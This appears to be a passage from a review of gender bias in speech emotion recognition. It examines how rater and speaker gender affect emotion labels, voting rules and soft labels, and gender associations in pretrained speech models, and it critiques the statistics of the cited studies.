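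The lower t values for female speakers similarly reflect a smaller sample. The corpus has 13,100 clips from men and 2,251 from women, almost six to one. If the rater effect were equally large for both, this imbalance alone would make t about 2.4 times as large for men's clips (ignoring repeated raters). The actual ratios are 2.2 for arousal and 2.1 for dominance, so there is little sign that female and male raters agree more about women's voices than about men's.

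In their discussion, Memon and colleagues call the difference in dominance the largest, but their table shows a higher t for arousal when all speakers are included. When they separate the speakers by gender, the t for dominance is only slightly higher than the t for arousal. A single cursor position determines the values on all three scales, so the three tests are not independent.

It is also unclear whether the value of M is correct. The formula requires the number of pairs of clips that share a rater. The average rater had 11 clips in this part of the analysis, so there must be at least 356,000 such pairs, counting each in both orders. Memon and colleagues describe M as the number of times any rater is repeated, which would be only about 32,000. If they used the smaller number, their t values are too high.

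They suggest the result may mean that women are better at perceiving emotion. But higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, and a higher valence rating means that a voice sounds more pleasant, not more emotional.

Memon and colleagues also compared the ratings of female and male speakers, separately for raters of each gender, and found no significant difference in either group. This is a weak test of whether raters treat female and male speakers alike, because the speakers were different people talking about different things. For instance, if the men in the news reports were more agitated than the women, raters who exaggerated women's agitation could still have given both the same average rating.

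In a much smaller experiment, reported in *The role of the age and gender*, Trinite, Zdanovica and colleagues (2024) asked 16 women and 16 men in Latvia to judge actors' voices. Here too, the women gave higher ratings, judging both anger and happiness as more intense in single words, phrases and a longer text. The statistics probably overstate the evidence. The z value for happy words is 5.8, but a rank test that counted each of the 32 listeners once could not produce a value above 4.8. Trinite and colleagues therefore seem to have treated ratings from the same person as independent, a problem that Memon and colleagues tried to correct.

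### Ratings of speech quality and attractiveness

Women do not give higher ratings for everything. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MOS-Bias*, analysed 39,365 ratings of how good speech sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the clips came from speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. The averages were:

| | Female speakers | Male speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Female listeners | 2.964 | 2.822 |
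| Male listeners | 3.065 | 2.925 |

Men gave scores about 0.10 higher than women did for speakers of both genders, and both groups scored female speakers about 0.14 higher than male speakers. There was practically no interaction between rater gender and speaker gender. The gap between men's and women's ratings fell from 0.17 for the worst clips to 0.03 for the best, so subtracting a fixed amount from men's ratings would not remove it.

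Ren and colleagues then trained a model on the average of all ratings. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.37 against men's ratings and 0.43 against women's, although women had supplied more of the ratings. They conclude that averaged labels lean towards men's standards. But women's ratings were more spread out, which tends to increase squared error, and the predictions correlated almost equally with men's ratings (0.81) and women's (0.80).

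Listener gender and speaker gender can interact in ratings of attractiveness. In *Who Finds This Voice Attractive?* (2024), male listeners preferred female voices to male ones, while female listeners showed no such preference. A study of one kind of judgement cannot establish which pattern to expect in another, so emotion ratings have to be measured separately.

### Who recognises emotions more accurately

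With acted speech, researchers can also check whether listeners choose the emotion that the actor intended. Lausen and Schacht (2018), in *Gender Differences in the Recognition of Vocal Emotions*, did this with 143 women and 147 men, all native speakers of German. Half heard real and invented words, while the other half heard real and invented sentences and wordless sounds such as laughter and crying. All the listeners chose between six emotions and neutral.

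In the word group, women chose the intended emotion 69% of the time and men 67%. In the sentence group, women did so 75% of the time and men 73%. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation between listeners, was 0.31 in both groups, which is fairly small. Neither difference was significant in a simple comparison of women and men. In a regression that accounted for age, confidence and the kind of recording, women had a significant advantage only in the word group.

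The next table shows results by emotion for invented sentences, where women had their clearest overall advantage, and for wordless sounds. Differences are in percentage points, with d in brackets. A plus sign means that women were the more accurate listeners or that listeners recognised the emotion more often in women's voices.

| Emotion | Listeners, invented sentences | Listeners, wordless sounds | Speakers, invented sentences | Speakers, wordless sounds |
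|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +5 (0.32) | −1 (0.07) | +29 (1.21) | +8 (0.32) |
| Disgust | +5 (0.28) | 0 (0.07) | −32 (1.42) | +31 (1.51) |
| Fear | +5 (0.30) | +1 (0.03) | +33 (1.18) | +13 (0.48) |
| Happiness | +6 (0.37) | +2 (0.27) | −20 (0.86) | +1 (0.12) |
| Neutral | 0 (0.02) | +1 (0.11) | +11 (0.89) | +3 (0.26) |
| Sadness | +4 (0.28) | 0 (0.04) | +24 (0.93) | +6 (0.48) |
| Surprise | −2 (0.12) | +5 (0.23) | +30 (1.19) | −10 (0.37) |

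After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lausen and Schacht found no significant difference between women and men in recognising any single emotion, in any type of recording. The largest difference was for disgust in invented words, which women recognised 65% of the time and men 56%.

The speaker differences look very large, partly because their d uses a different standard deviation, that of each listener's difference between female and male speakers. A bigger problem is that only one woman and one man spoke the invented sentences, as in seven of the nine sets of recordings. Listeners recognised the man's disgust 32 points more often than the woman's, but he may have been better at acting it.

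Only two sets had more speakers. In one, 22 drama students said the name "Anna", and listeners recognised the emotion more often in men (67% against 59%). In the other, ten actors made the wordless sounds, and listeners recognised the emotion more often in women (84% against 77%). These opposite results don't support a general rule about whose emotions are easier to hear.

Lausen and Schacht found no overall interaction between the listener's and the speaker's gender, meaning that listeners were not especially good at understanding speakers of their own gender. If this also holds for annotators, replacing men with women on a panel would improve about two answers in a hundred, with about the same improvement for female and male speakers. The small effect of the listener's gender fits an analysis that Lausen and Schacht cite, in which the correlation between gender and accuracy was 0.06 for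 voices and 0.16 for faces.

All of this concerns acted speech, in which the emotion is usually clear. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues expect raters' backgrounds to matter more for natural speech, such as the WhatsApp messages they studied, because it lacks stereotypical emotion and is harder to label. But they did not compare female and male raters.

### Higher ratings for women speaking the same lines

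RAVDESS is a better test of the speaker effect than podcasts and news, because all its actors speak the same two sentences under the same instructions. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, checked the corpus for this effect before using its human ratings to assess language models. Ten people had rated each recording's emotional intensity from 1 to 5, and Licht uses these ratings as a measure of arousal.

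Licht compared female and male actors after adjusting for emotion, sentence, repetition and instructed intensity (normal or strong). Ratings of the female actors were about 0.055 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.22 points on the original scale. That is larger than any difference in average activation or dominance mentioned so far, but the estimate is rough because the 624 recordings Licht used come from only twelve of the 24 actors.

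Treating all the recordings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.072. Grouping them by actor, as one should when the same person appears 52 times, widens it to 0.011 to 0.099. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a few unusually expressive women could account for much of it. The recordings are also videos, so the raters may have been responding to faces as much as to voices.

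This seems to conflict with Memon and colleagues' data, which showed no speaker effect. A difference of 0.055 would be 0.11 on their scale from −1 to 1. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5, their sample should have been large enough to detect that difference, even if repeated ratings by the same people tripled the uncertainty. Either the effect is smaller in natural speech, or differences in what the women and men said masked it.

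Licht leaves open whether the raters were biased or the women really performed with more intensity. The performers all received the same instructions but may still have performed differently. A real difference is plausible because, in the acoustic measurements of RAVDESS described earlier, emotion changed women's and men's pitch by different amounts. If the difference is real, lowering the women's ratings to match the men's would introduce a bias.

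### Stereotypes and how to test for them

Raters' expectations may affect which emotions they hear. According to *Not Only Top-Down*, a paper on gender stereotypes of emotion, people generally believe that sadness, happiness, fear and surprise are more common in women, and that anger, contempt and disgust are typically masculine. A rater who shares these beliefs might, when unsure, label an excited woman happy and an equally excited man angry.

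Some of the gaps in *Emo-bias* fit this list, such as the better recognition of happiness in women and of contempt in men. Others contradict it, such as the better recognition of anger in women on MSP-Podcast. Even a match would not prove much, because women and men may really differ in how often they express some emotions, and people's beliefs may partly reflect that.

Research on faces can separate bias from expression by comparing people who make the same facial movements. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) does this with photographs of women and men who raise their cheeks and pull up the corners of their mouths equally strongly. Raters labelled the women as happy more often in all four datasets. Anger labels also differed between women and men with the same facial movements in everyday photographs, but not in laboratory ones.

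This method is hard to apply to voices because the same pitch can be high for a man and low for a woman. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as equal vocal expression, for example the same rise above the speaker's own neutral pitch.

Studies of babies' cries avoid this difficulty, because girls' and boys' cries do not differ in pitch. Reby, Levréro and colleagues (2016), in *Sex stereotypes influence adults' perception of babies' cries*, recorded 15 boys and 13 girls and found no reliable acoustic difference between them. They then used software to shift cries from 24 of the babies to five different pitches, changing nothing else. Listeners attributed the lowest-pitched version to a boy 82.5% of the time and the highest-pitched to a girl about as often.

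In the part of the experiment most relevant to annotation, one group of adults were told the cries came from boys, another group were told the same cries came from girls, and both rated how much discomfort the baby expressed. The women's ratings did not depend on the baby's supposed sex. The men heard more discomfort in supposed boys, especially in low-pitched cries. Reby and colleagues suggest that men expect boys to have lower voices, so a given pitch sounds more distressed when they believe it comes from a boy.

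If raters judged adults in this way, they would hear more agitation in a man's voice than in a woman's at the same pitch. That could be a sensible adjustment, since the man's voice would be further above its usual pitch. With babies it is an error, because boys' and girls' voices do not differ in pitch.

The evidence for the men's bias is weak. Only 17 men took part, six of whom heard the cries as boys'. Across all pitches, men and women did not differ significantly in how they responded to the baby's supposed sex (p = 0.22). The difference was significant only when the analysis let it vary with pitch (p = 0.04), and it did not appear in the main analysis of the unaltered cries.

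Raters can also misjudge one gender's emotions more often when they only read text. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examines 1,001 short descriptions of events whose writers had named the emotion they felt. Five people read each description with the emotion word removed and chose an emotion. The most common answer was wrong for 23.4% of the men's descriptions and 18.2% of the women's, a barely statistically significant difference. Perhaps the men described their feelings less clearly, or chose events that could cause several emotions. Labels for men's speech could be less accurate for the same reasons, even if raters ignored the voice.

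Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey of more than 400 studies of speech technology identifies subjective emotion labels as one source of bias. Yet no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether raters' gender stereotypes affect the labels in an emotional speech corpus. Researchers could adapt the experiment with babies' cries by selecting adult voices whose gender listeners cannot reliably guess, then telling half the raters that each speaker is a woman and the other half that the speaker is a man. Since both halves would hear the same recordings, a consistent difference in their ratings could only come from what they believed about the speaker.

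## How ratings become labels and what the labels leave out

Even if raters judge women's and men's voices by the same standard, the label that combines their answers may differ from what the women or the men on the panel heard, or from what the speaker felt. The term "label mismatch" covers both problems. A better way of counting votes can help when the label leaves out some raters' answers, but not when all the raters misjudged the speaker.

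### When the vote leaves out one gender

Suppose two men and one woman rate a clip. Both men hear neutral speech, and the woman hears happiness. The majority label is "neutral", which doesn't record that the only woman disagreed. If this happened often, a system trained on these labels would learn to match the men's ratings.

Measuring how often this happens is harder than it seems. Suppose the three raters hear equally well, so that each is equally likely to be the one who disagrees with the other two. The table shows three clips with the voted label "neutral".

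| Odd one out | First man | Second man | Woman | Men's consensus | Who matches the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | neutral | neutral | happy | neutral | men only |
| First man | happy | neutral | neutral | none | woman only |
| Second man | neutral | happy | neutral | none | woman only |

If the two men count as not matching the vote whenever they disagree with each other, the woman matches the vote on two of the three clips and the men match it on only one. The gender with fewer raters therefore seems to have more influence, even though each rater has one vote and none hears better than the others.

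### Six raters and 7,362 clips

In *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness* (2023), Chien and Lee compared men's and women's ratings with the voted labels in IEMOCAP. Two men and four women rated this corpus, and at least three of them rated each clip. The table's last column covers only the clips where one gender's consensus matched the voted label and the other's did not.

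| Voted label | Clips | Men match | Women match | Clips only one gender matches | Share of these matched by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,706 | 90.04% | 34.82% | 1,323 | 87.30% |
| Happiness | 1,633 | 91.73% | 80.96% | 446 | 69.73% |
| Anger | 1,099 | 90.81% | 50.77% | 628 | 85.03% |
| Sadness | 1,080 | 85.83% | 53.80% | 628 | 77.55% |
| Frustration | 1,844 | 29.18% | 75.70% | 1,299 | 33.95% |
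| All | 7,362 | 80.66% | 59.85% | 4,324 | 67.72% |

The men's 29.18% for frustration is probably a mistake. Both genders matched the vote on 545 of the frustrated clips, and the men alone matched it on 34% of the other 1,299. So the men matched it on about 986 of 1,844 clips, or 53%. That also fits their overall result of 80.66%, whereas 29.18% would bring it down to about 75%. Women still matched the vote on frustration more often than men, but by 22 points instead of 47.

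Chien and Lee conclude that women and men perceive emotion very differently, but the overall 21-point gap could come entirely from the counting method. If the six raters were assigned at random, the most likely panel for a clip would be one man and two women. If most clips had this panel and all the raters heard emotion alike, the man would match the vote on two thirds (66.7%) of the clips where the panel split, close to the actual figure of 67.7%.

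This explanation depends on who rated which clips, which Chien and Lee do not report. If most panels had two men and one woman, and men and women heard emotion the same way, the men's ratings would match the final label on only a third of the split clips. In that case, 67.7% would be strong evidence that the labels follow the men's ratings. The explanation also assumes that when two raters of the same gender disagree, their gender counts as not matching the label. The results fit this assumption, because the men's and women's shares of the split clips add up to 100% for every emotion, as they do in the example.

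Counting alone cannot explain the differences between emotions. If all the raters heard alike, the men's share would be the same for all five emotions, but it ranges from 34% for frustration to 87% for neutral speech. The raters evidently used these labels differently, but this may not reflect gender. There were only two men, so one who seldom chose "frustration" would be half the group. One woman who often chose "frustration" where her colleagues chose "neutral" could also noticeably lower the women's match on neutral clips. The evidence that women and men rate differently in general comes from much larger groups, such as the 3,343 raters in the study by Memon and colleagues.

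### Do raters agree more with their own gender?

Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, extended the comparison to BIIC-Podcast, which 30 men and 59 women rated. They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among raters that is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Corpus | All raters | Men only | Women only |
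|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.446 | 0.467 | 0.434 |
| BIIC-Podcast | 0.421 | 0.372 | 0.413 |

If gender caused most of the disagreement, raters should agree more with their own gender than with everyone together. Only the men in IEMOCAP do, by 0.021, and they are a single pair. That difference is too small to support the conclusion Chien and Lee draw from it, that gender is the main cause of bias in IEMOCAP. On BIIC-Podcast, they find that differences between individuals matter more than gender.

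How often women's and men's ratings match the vote also follows a different pattern in BIIC-Podcast than in IEMOCAP. In BIIC-Podcast, women's ratings matched the vote more often for happiness (88% against 74%) and sadness (81% against 72%), while men's matched more often for anger (87% against 73%) and neutral speech (77% against 69%). In IEMOCAP, men's ratings matched more often for sadness, by 32 percentage points.

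Chien and Lee report overall matches of 63.56% for men and 70.03% for women on BIIC-Podcast. The men's overall figure cannot be right, because it is lower than the men's figure for each of the four emotions. Weighting each emotion by its number of clips gives about 76% for men and 78% for women. Chien and Lee suggest that a larger pool of raters reduces the effect of gender. It would also reduce the effect of individual raters' habits, which cannot be separated from gender in IEMOCAP.

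### Predicting what women or men would hear

In their 2023 study, Chien and Lee also built a system that lets users choose between the men's view of a clip, the women's view and one meant to favour neither. It has two stages:

1. A network learns to predict the voted label. Adversarial training discourages it from keeping information about which gender's raters matched that label. A further penalty reduces the Wasserstein distance between the two groups of clips, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one group's distribution into the other's.
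2. Another network starts from the result and learns the men's and women's labels. It groups examples that share a rater gender and pushes the two genders' examples apart.

The parity gap between rater genders fell for all five emotions, for instance from 0.650 to 0.350 for neutral speech and from 0.626 to 0.448 for frustration. Chien and Lee describe the loss in accuracy as slight. On clips where both genders matched the vote, F1 fell by less than 2 points for four emotions. It fell by 8.5 points for sadness, which they leave out of that description.

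Parity is also a questionable goal here. Chien and Lee appear to compare the clips that only the men matched with those that only the women matched. The voted label is frustration for about 15% of the men's clips and 61% of the women's. A classifier that reproduced every voted label would therefore have a parity gap of 0.46 for frustration, slightly larger than the debiased system's 0.448.

In nine of ten comparisons, the second stage predicted the men's or women's labels better than a plain network did. For neutral speech, F1 rose from 68 to 81 against the men's labels and from 62 to 87 against the women's. The exception was the men's labels for sadness, where F1 fell from 82 to 79. Chien and Lee tested on new speakers but with the same six raters, so the "male view" is the view of two particular men. They did not compare the system's scores for female and male speakers, so it is unclear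 whether the system narrowed the gender gap.

A later study, *Balancing Speaker-Rater Fairness for Gender-Neutral Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), looked at speakers and raters together. According to Chien and Lee's *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems*, they and their colleague Upadhyay built two models for the study. One removes information about the speaker's gender, and the other removes information about the raters' gender. They measured both kinds of parity gap for each model.

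Each model reduced the gap it was designed to reduce but did substantially worse on the other. The size of this effect is unclear because the tutorial gives no figures, but its direction is plausible because neither model's training limits the other gap. Developers who remove a bias on the raters' side therefore still need to compare results for female and male speakers.

Treating groups alike can also make predictions for similar clips less consistent. In their 2024 comparison of IEMOCAP and BIIC-Podcast, Chien and Lee gradually removed more information about rater gender and checked whether similar clips still received similar predictions. Consistency fell by less than 4% on IEMOCAP and by up to about 20% on BIIC-Podcast.

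### Clips without a winner

Some clips get no voted label, and the number depends on the voting rule. A majority rule requires one emotion to get more than half the votes, while a plurality rule requires only that it get more votes than any other. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) calculated how much data each rule removes from four English corpora.

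| Corpus | Clips lost, majority | Clips lost, plurality | Ratings lost, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9.2% | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| MSP-Podcast | 44.8% | 19.9% | 49.2% |
| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 25.3% | 45.7% |

The last column also counts the outvoted ratings on the remaining clips. Nearly half of the ratings in MSP-Podcast therefore have no effect on a system trained on voted labels, except to determine which clips are left out of its training data.

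One clip in IEMOCAP received two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness. All five votes were for negative emotions, but the vote produced no label because frustration and anger tied. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports that the raters agreed unanimously on 24% of the corpus's clips and by two to one on 51%, while 25% had no winning emotion.

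If raters split more often over one gender's voices, discarding these clips would do two kinds of damage. It would change the training data, because that gender would lose more clips and perhaps more of certain emotions. It could also hide a gap in the test. Suppose a system gives an acceptable answer for 70% of the clips with a winner and 40% of those without one, whatever the speaker's gender:

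| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a winner | 80 | 60 |
| Clips without a winner | 20 | 40 |
| Acceptable answers, all clips | 64% | 58% |
| Acceptable answers, only clips with a winner | 70% | 70% |

The system performs 6 points worse for men, but the usual test shows no gap. This example assumes that raters disagree more about men, and there is little evidence either way. Chou's figures combine female and male speakers, and published counts by speaker gender are hard to find. Anyone with the individual ratings and the speakers' genders could calculate these counts.

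Chou proposes an "all-inclusive rule" that keeps every clip and every vote. Systems trained this way generally did better across the four corpora than those trained only on clips where one emotion won a majority or plurality of votes. Chou leaves differences between genders to future work, so it remains open whether the rule helps one gender more.

### What soft labels keep

Soft labels keep the outvoted answers. In the example with two men and one woman, the soft label is 0.67 for neutral and 0.33 for happiness, but it doesn't record that the woman was the one who heard happiness. A soft label also still depends on who was on the panel. If the panel had been two women who heard happiness and one man who heard neutral, the shares would be reversed.

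One solution is to average the women's and men's shares separately and give each average half the weight. Both panels would then produce 0.5 for neutral and 0.5 for happiness. The drawback is that one person's answer, even a mistaken one, would determine half the label.

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) tested what a system gains from soft labels. They used Emozionalmente, a corpus of acted Italian speech in which five listeners judged each of 6,902 clips. They trained small classifiers on top of three pretrained speech models, once with voted labels and once with soft ones.

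The average recall of the voted emotion hardly changed, at 0.731 with voted labels and 0.736 with soft ones. The classifiers' probabilities came much closer to the listeners' vote shares, with the squared distance between them (the Brier score) falling from 0.236 to 0.162. Training with soft labels helped the classifiers predict when listeners would disagree, but had little effect on which emotion they ranked first. A gender gap in recall or F1 usually depends on that top choice, so soft labels alone may do little to reduce it.

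Mitra and colleagues trained a classifier on the raters' vote shares, and it still recognised women's emotions less well than men's. But without the same comparison for a classifier trained on voted labels, we cannot tell whether these soft labels narrowed the gap.

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues kept only clips with a majority label, which removed the clips on which soft and voted labels differ most. The gender gaps they found with soft labels therefore provide little evidence about ambiguous speech.

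### Intended, perceived and felt emotion

Five raters can all agree and still be wrong about what a speaker feels. A furious caller may sound calm, for example, and all five may hear neutral speech. An actor can also sound angry without feeling anger. The emotion a speaker intends to express, the emotion listeners perceive and the emotion the speaker feels should therefore be distinguished.

Emozionalmente shows how far intended and perceived emotion can differ. Individual listeners chose the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, while the emotion with the most votes matched it in 79.1% of the clips. Voting corrects many individual mistakes, but fewer when listeners disagree. The vote matched the intended emotion on all 1,792 unanimous clips, but on only 48% of clips where the winning emotion got two of the five votes.

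Some corpora leave such clips out. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MES-P*, criticise the common practice of rejecting recordings when most raters do not hear the intended emotion. In their own Mandarin corpus, amateur speakers acted neutral speech and both moderate and intense joy, anger and sadness. They saved only the takes they thought conveyed the emotion. Seven raters then placed each recording on scales of valence and arousal, and Xiao and colleagues kept both the speaker's intention and the raters' judgement.

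Rejecting recordings whose emotion raters misidentify could make a corpus less representative of one gender. If raters expected women's anger to be loud, for example, they would tend to misjudge quiet anger from women, and the corpus would lose those recordings. The remaining recordings would then match the raters' expectation.

CREMA-D allows a rough comparison by speaker gender. Its actors intended about a sixth of the clips to be neutral. In the *EMO-Debias* test set, raters heard neutral speech in half of the women's clips and about two thirds of the men's, which suggests that listeners missed the intended emotion more often in men's speech. The comparison covers only one test set and only clips where a majority of raters agreed on the emotion, and the men may have acted with more restraint.

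Felt emotion is the hardest to study because researchers have to ask the speaker. The clearest comparison by gender comes from written text. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, mentioned earlier for its majority labels, also reports that individual readers missed the emotion the writer had named 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% of the time for women's.

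The reported p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence because the test assumes that all 5,005 answers are independent, but five people judged each description. Majority voting made the labels more accurate for both genders but did not narrow the gap between them, which was 4.2 points for individual answers and 5.2 points for majority labels.

The main part of the study covers 1.7 million posts that users of the social media platform TalkLife had tagged with their own mood. Automatic classifiers confused positive and negative moods more often in posts by men than in posts by women. In the planned tests, no classifier had a significantly higher error rate for women.

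Both results concern writing, not speech. In a recording, a man's voice might help listeners recognize emotion that his words don't express, or it might mislead them further.

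## What pretraining and the training objective add

Most current systems train their emotion classifier on top of a network that learned to represent speech before it received any emotion labels. Whatever this network learned about women's and men's voices stays in the system. The training objective, the quantity that training minimises, can widen or narrow a gender gap because it determines how much an error on a woman's clip counts relative to an error on a man's.

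### How a pretrained model is made and reused

Pretrained models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM turn each short piece of audio into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and learn by filling in hidden pieces. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the right piece from a set that includes wrong ones. HuBERT sorts short stretches of sound into clusters, initially by their MFCCs, and learns to predict the cluster of each hidden stretch. WavLM is trained like HuBERT, but with noise mixed into a fifth of the recordings.

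Much of the pretraining speech comes from LibriVox, where volunteers read books aloud. *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which women made up 45.3% of the contributors whose names suggested a gender. Women are therefore not obviously underrepresented at this stage, although the analysis counted people rather than hours of speech.

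Developers can either train a small classifier on the unchanged network's embeddings or fine-tune the network by training it further on clips with emotion labels. Each layer produces its own embedding of a clip, and the classifier usually learns how much weight to give each layer.

### Why the representations carry gender

These objectives don't refer to gender, but a speaker's usual pitch and formants stay roughly the same throughout a recording, so they help predict what a hidden stretch sounds like. In HuBERT, the same vowel may fall into different clusters for a woman and a man because their MFCCs differ. A network that represents the kind of voice will then predict the clusters better.

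Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the embeddings. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) applies probes to Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in audio without a separate speech network. In its deeper layers, speech sounds and individual speakers became much harder to identify, while gender and pitch remained easier to identify. Probes can also work on new voices. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) trained probes on synthetic voices, and the predictions matched the self-reported gender of real people on video calls 96.2% of the time.

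An emotion classifier may ignore gender even when a probe can detect it in the model's representations. It might also use gender as a clue to emotion, for instance when the training data contain far more sad women than sad men. Or it might use gender to interpret the sound correctly, since a pitch of 180 Hz is high for most men but not for most women. In that case, removing gender would make the system less fair.

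Researchers can test whether the speaker information in a model contributes to the gap by removing that information and measuring the gap again. Lin and colleagues' 2026 survey describes two attempts to remove such information, both in speech recognition. Krishnan and colleagues erased the gender information that a linear probe could read, and the recognisers lost little accuracy when the erasure was applied to their final layers. Parekh partly removed accent information from another recogniser, and both the overall error rate and the gap between accents grew, because the accent information overlapped with information that the recogniser needed. Removing gender information from an emotion recogniser may have effects closer to those Parekh found, because pitch helps to reveal both the speaker's gender and the emotion.

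### A test for associations

Slaughter and colleagues tested whether women's voices lie closer than men's to pleasant speech in speech embeddings. Their Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) adapts a psychological test of people's unspoken associations.

The test uses recordings of women, recordings of men, and two sets of emotional speech that listeners rated as pleasant (A) or unpleasant (B). It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each woman's or man's recording w receives a score:

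s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size d compares the women's scores with the men's:

d = (mean s of women − mean s of men) / standard deviation of s over all women and men

Here is an invented example with four voices:

| Voice | Similarity to pleasant speech | Similarity to unpleasant speech | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
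| Second woman | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| First man | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Second man | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The women average 0.03 and the men 0.01. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0141, so d is 0.02 / 0.0141 = 1.41. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, but d is very large because it measures how consistently the two groups differ, not how far apart they are. With equal numbers of women and men, d cannot exceed 2, and (d/2)² is the share of the variation in s that gender accounts for, which is half in this example.

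### What the test finds in pretrained models

Slaughter and colleagues tested 16 models: three versions each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and seven of Whisper, which was trained on speech paired with transcripts. For the gender test, they used 60 recordings of women and 60 of men, matched by age, all American native English speakers reading the same paragraph. The emotional speech came from six young actors. For each actor, they used the ten recordings that listeners had rated most pleasant and the ten rated least pleasant, so neither set contained more of one gender.

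In 14 of the 16 models, women's voices were closer to pleasant speech than men's were. Slaughter and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from their training recordings, for example if women sounded pleasant more often in them.

Sound alone may explain part of the bias. *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of test to ordinary acoustic features, which involve no learning, and to networks all trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

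| Representation | d for gender |
|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 0.03 |
| MFCCs | 0.50 |
| wav2vec 2.0, three wide layers | 0.07 |
| wav2vec 2.0, twelve narrow layers | 0.85 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 1.21 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 0.58 |
| HuBERT Base | 1.04 |

MFCCs cannot have learned a stereotype, but they already produce a medium effect, so the pleasant recordings must resemble women's voices acoustically. The two small wav2vec 2.0 networks have about the same number of parameters and were trained on the same speech, but they score 0.07 and 0.85, so the shape of the network matters a great deal.

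The score tended to be higher late in pretraining than early, and most of the networks scored higher than every acoustic feature, so pretraining probably strengthens the association. But a large d can arise without any social pattern in the training speech, and it is not yet evidence of errors in emotion recognition.

### Does the association reach the predictions?

Slaughter and colleagues next trained small networks on top of the 16 models to predict valence, using 1,800 recordings by the same six actors. They then applied these networks to the voices from the association tests. In 66 of 96 comparisons (69%), the group closer to pleasant speech in the pretrained model also received the higher predicted valence.

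Only 16 of the 96 comparisons concern gender. The others concern disability, race, accent, age, and human versus synthetic voices. Averaged over all models, predicted valence was higher for women, as expected.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that one bias causes the other. Suppose 14 of 16 pretrained models favour women, and so do 14 of the 16 valence predictors. Even if the two biases were unrelated, their directions would match about 78% of the time (0.875² + 0.125²), because most models and most predictors favour women. A stronger test is whether the pretrained models with the largest associations lead to the largest gaps.

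Lin and colleagues ran that test in *Emo-bias*. All 15 of their pretrained models placed women's voices closer to pleasant speech, with d between 0.29 and 1.77 and above 0.8 in ten of them. They then correlated d with the valence gap described earlier, which is positive when a system's F1 favours women more on positive emotions than on negative ones. They repeated this with four sources of pleasant and unpleasant speech. The first row of the table uses the same actors as Slaughter and colleagues.

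| Source of emotional speech | BIIC-Podcast | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MSP-IMPROV | NNIME | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six actors | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| NNIME | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| MSP-Podcast | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.32 |

With 15 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. Two correlations do, and they have opposite signs. On MSP-Podcast, the correlation is 0.44 with one source of emotional speech and −0.43 with another. Individual models show no consistent pattern either. On BIIC-Podcast, WavLM has a d of 1.43 and a valence gap of 10.7 points, while Modified CPC has a d of 0.53 and a gap of 41.0 points.

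Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the pretrained representation hardly carries over to emotion recognition. Fifteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a strong, general link would have shown up.

*Emo-bias* offers two reasons for its disagreement with Slaughter and colleagues. One is that the earlier study used less training data. It trained its valence predictors on 1,800 clips, while every system in *Emo-bias* had at least 4,000. A classifier with little data may depend more on how the pretrained model arranges the clips. This explanation is plausible but untested, and training the same classifier on 1,800 and then on 4,000 clips would test it.

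The other reason is that Slaughter and colleagues compared only the direction of bias, while *Emo-bias* compared its size. This can't be the whole explanation, because the directions in *Emo-bias* don't agree either. All 15 pretrained models associate women with pleasant speech, but the valence gap is negative for all 15 on MSP-IMPROV and positive on the two Mandarin corpora. The pretrained models are the same for every corpus, so the emotion corpus must determine the gap's direction.

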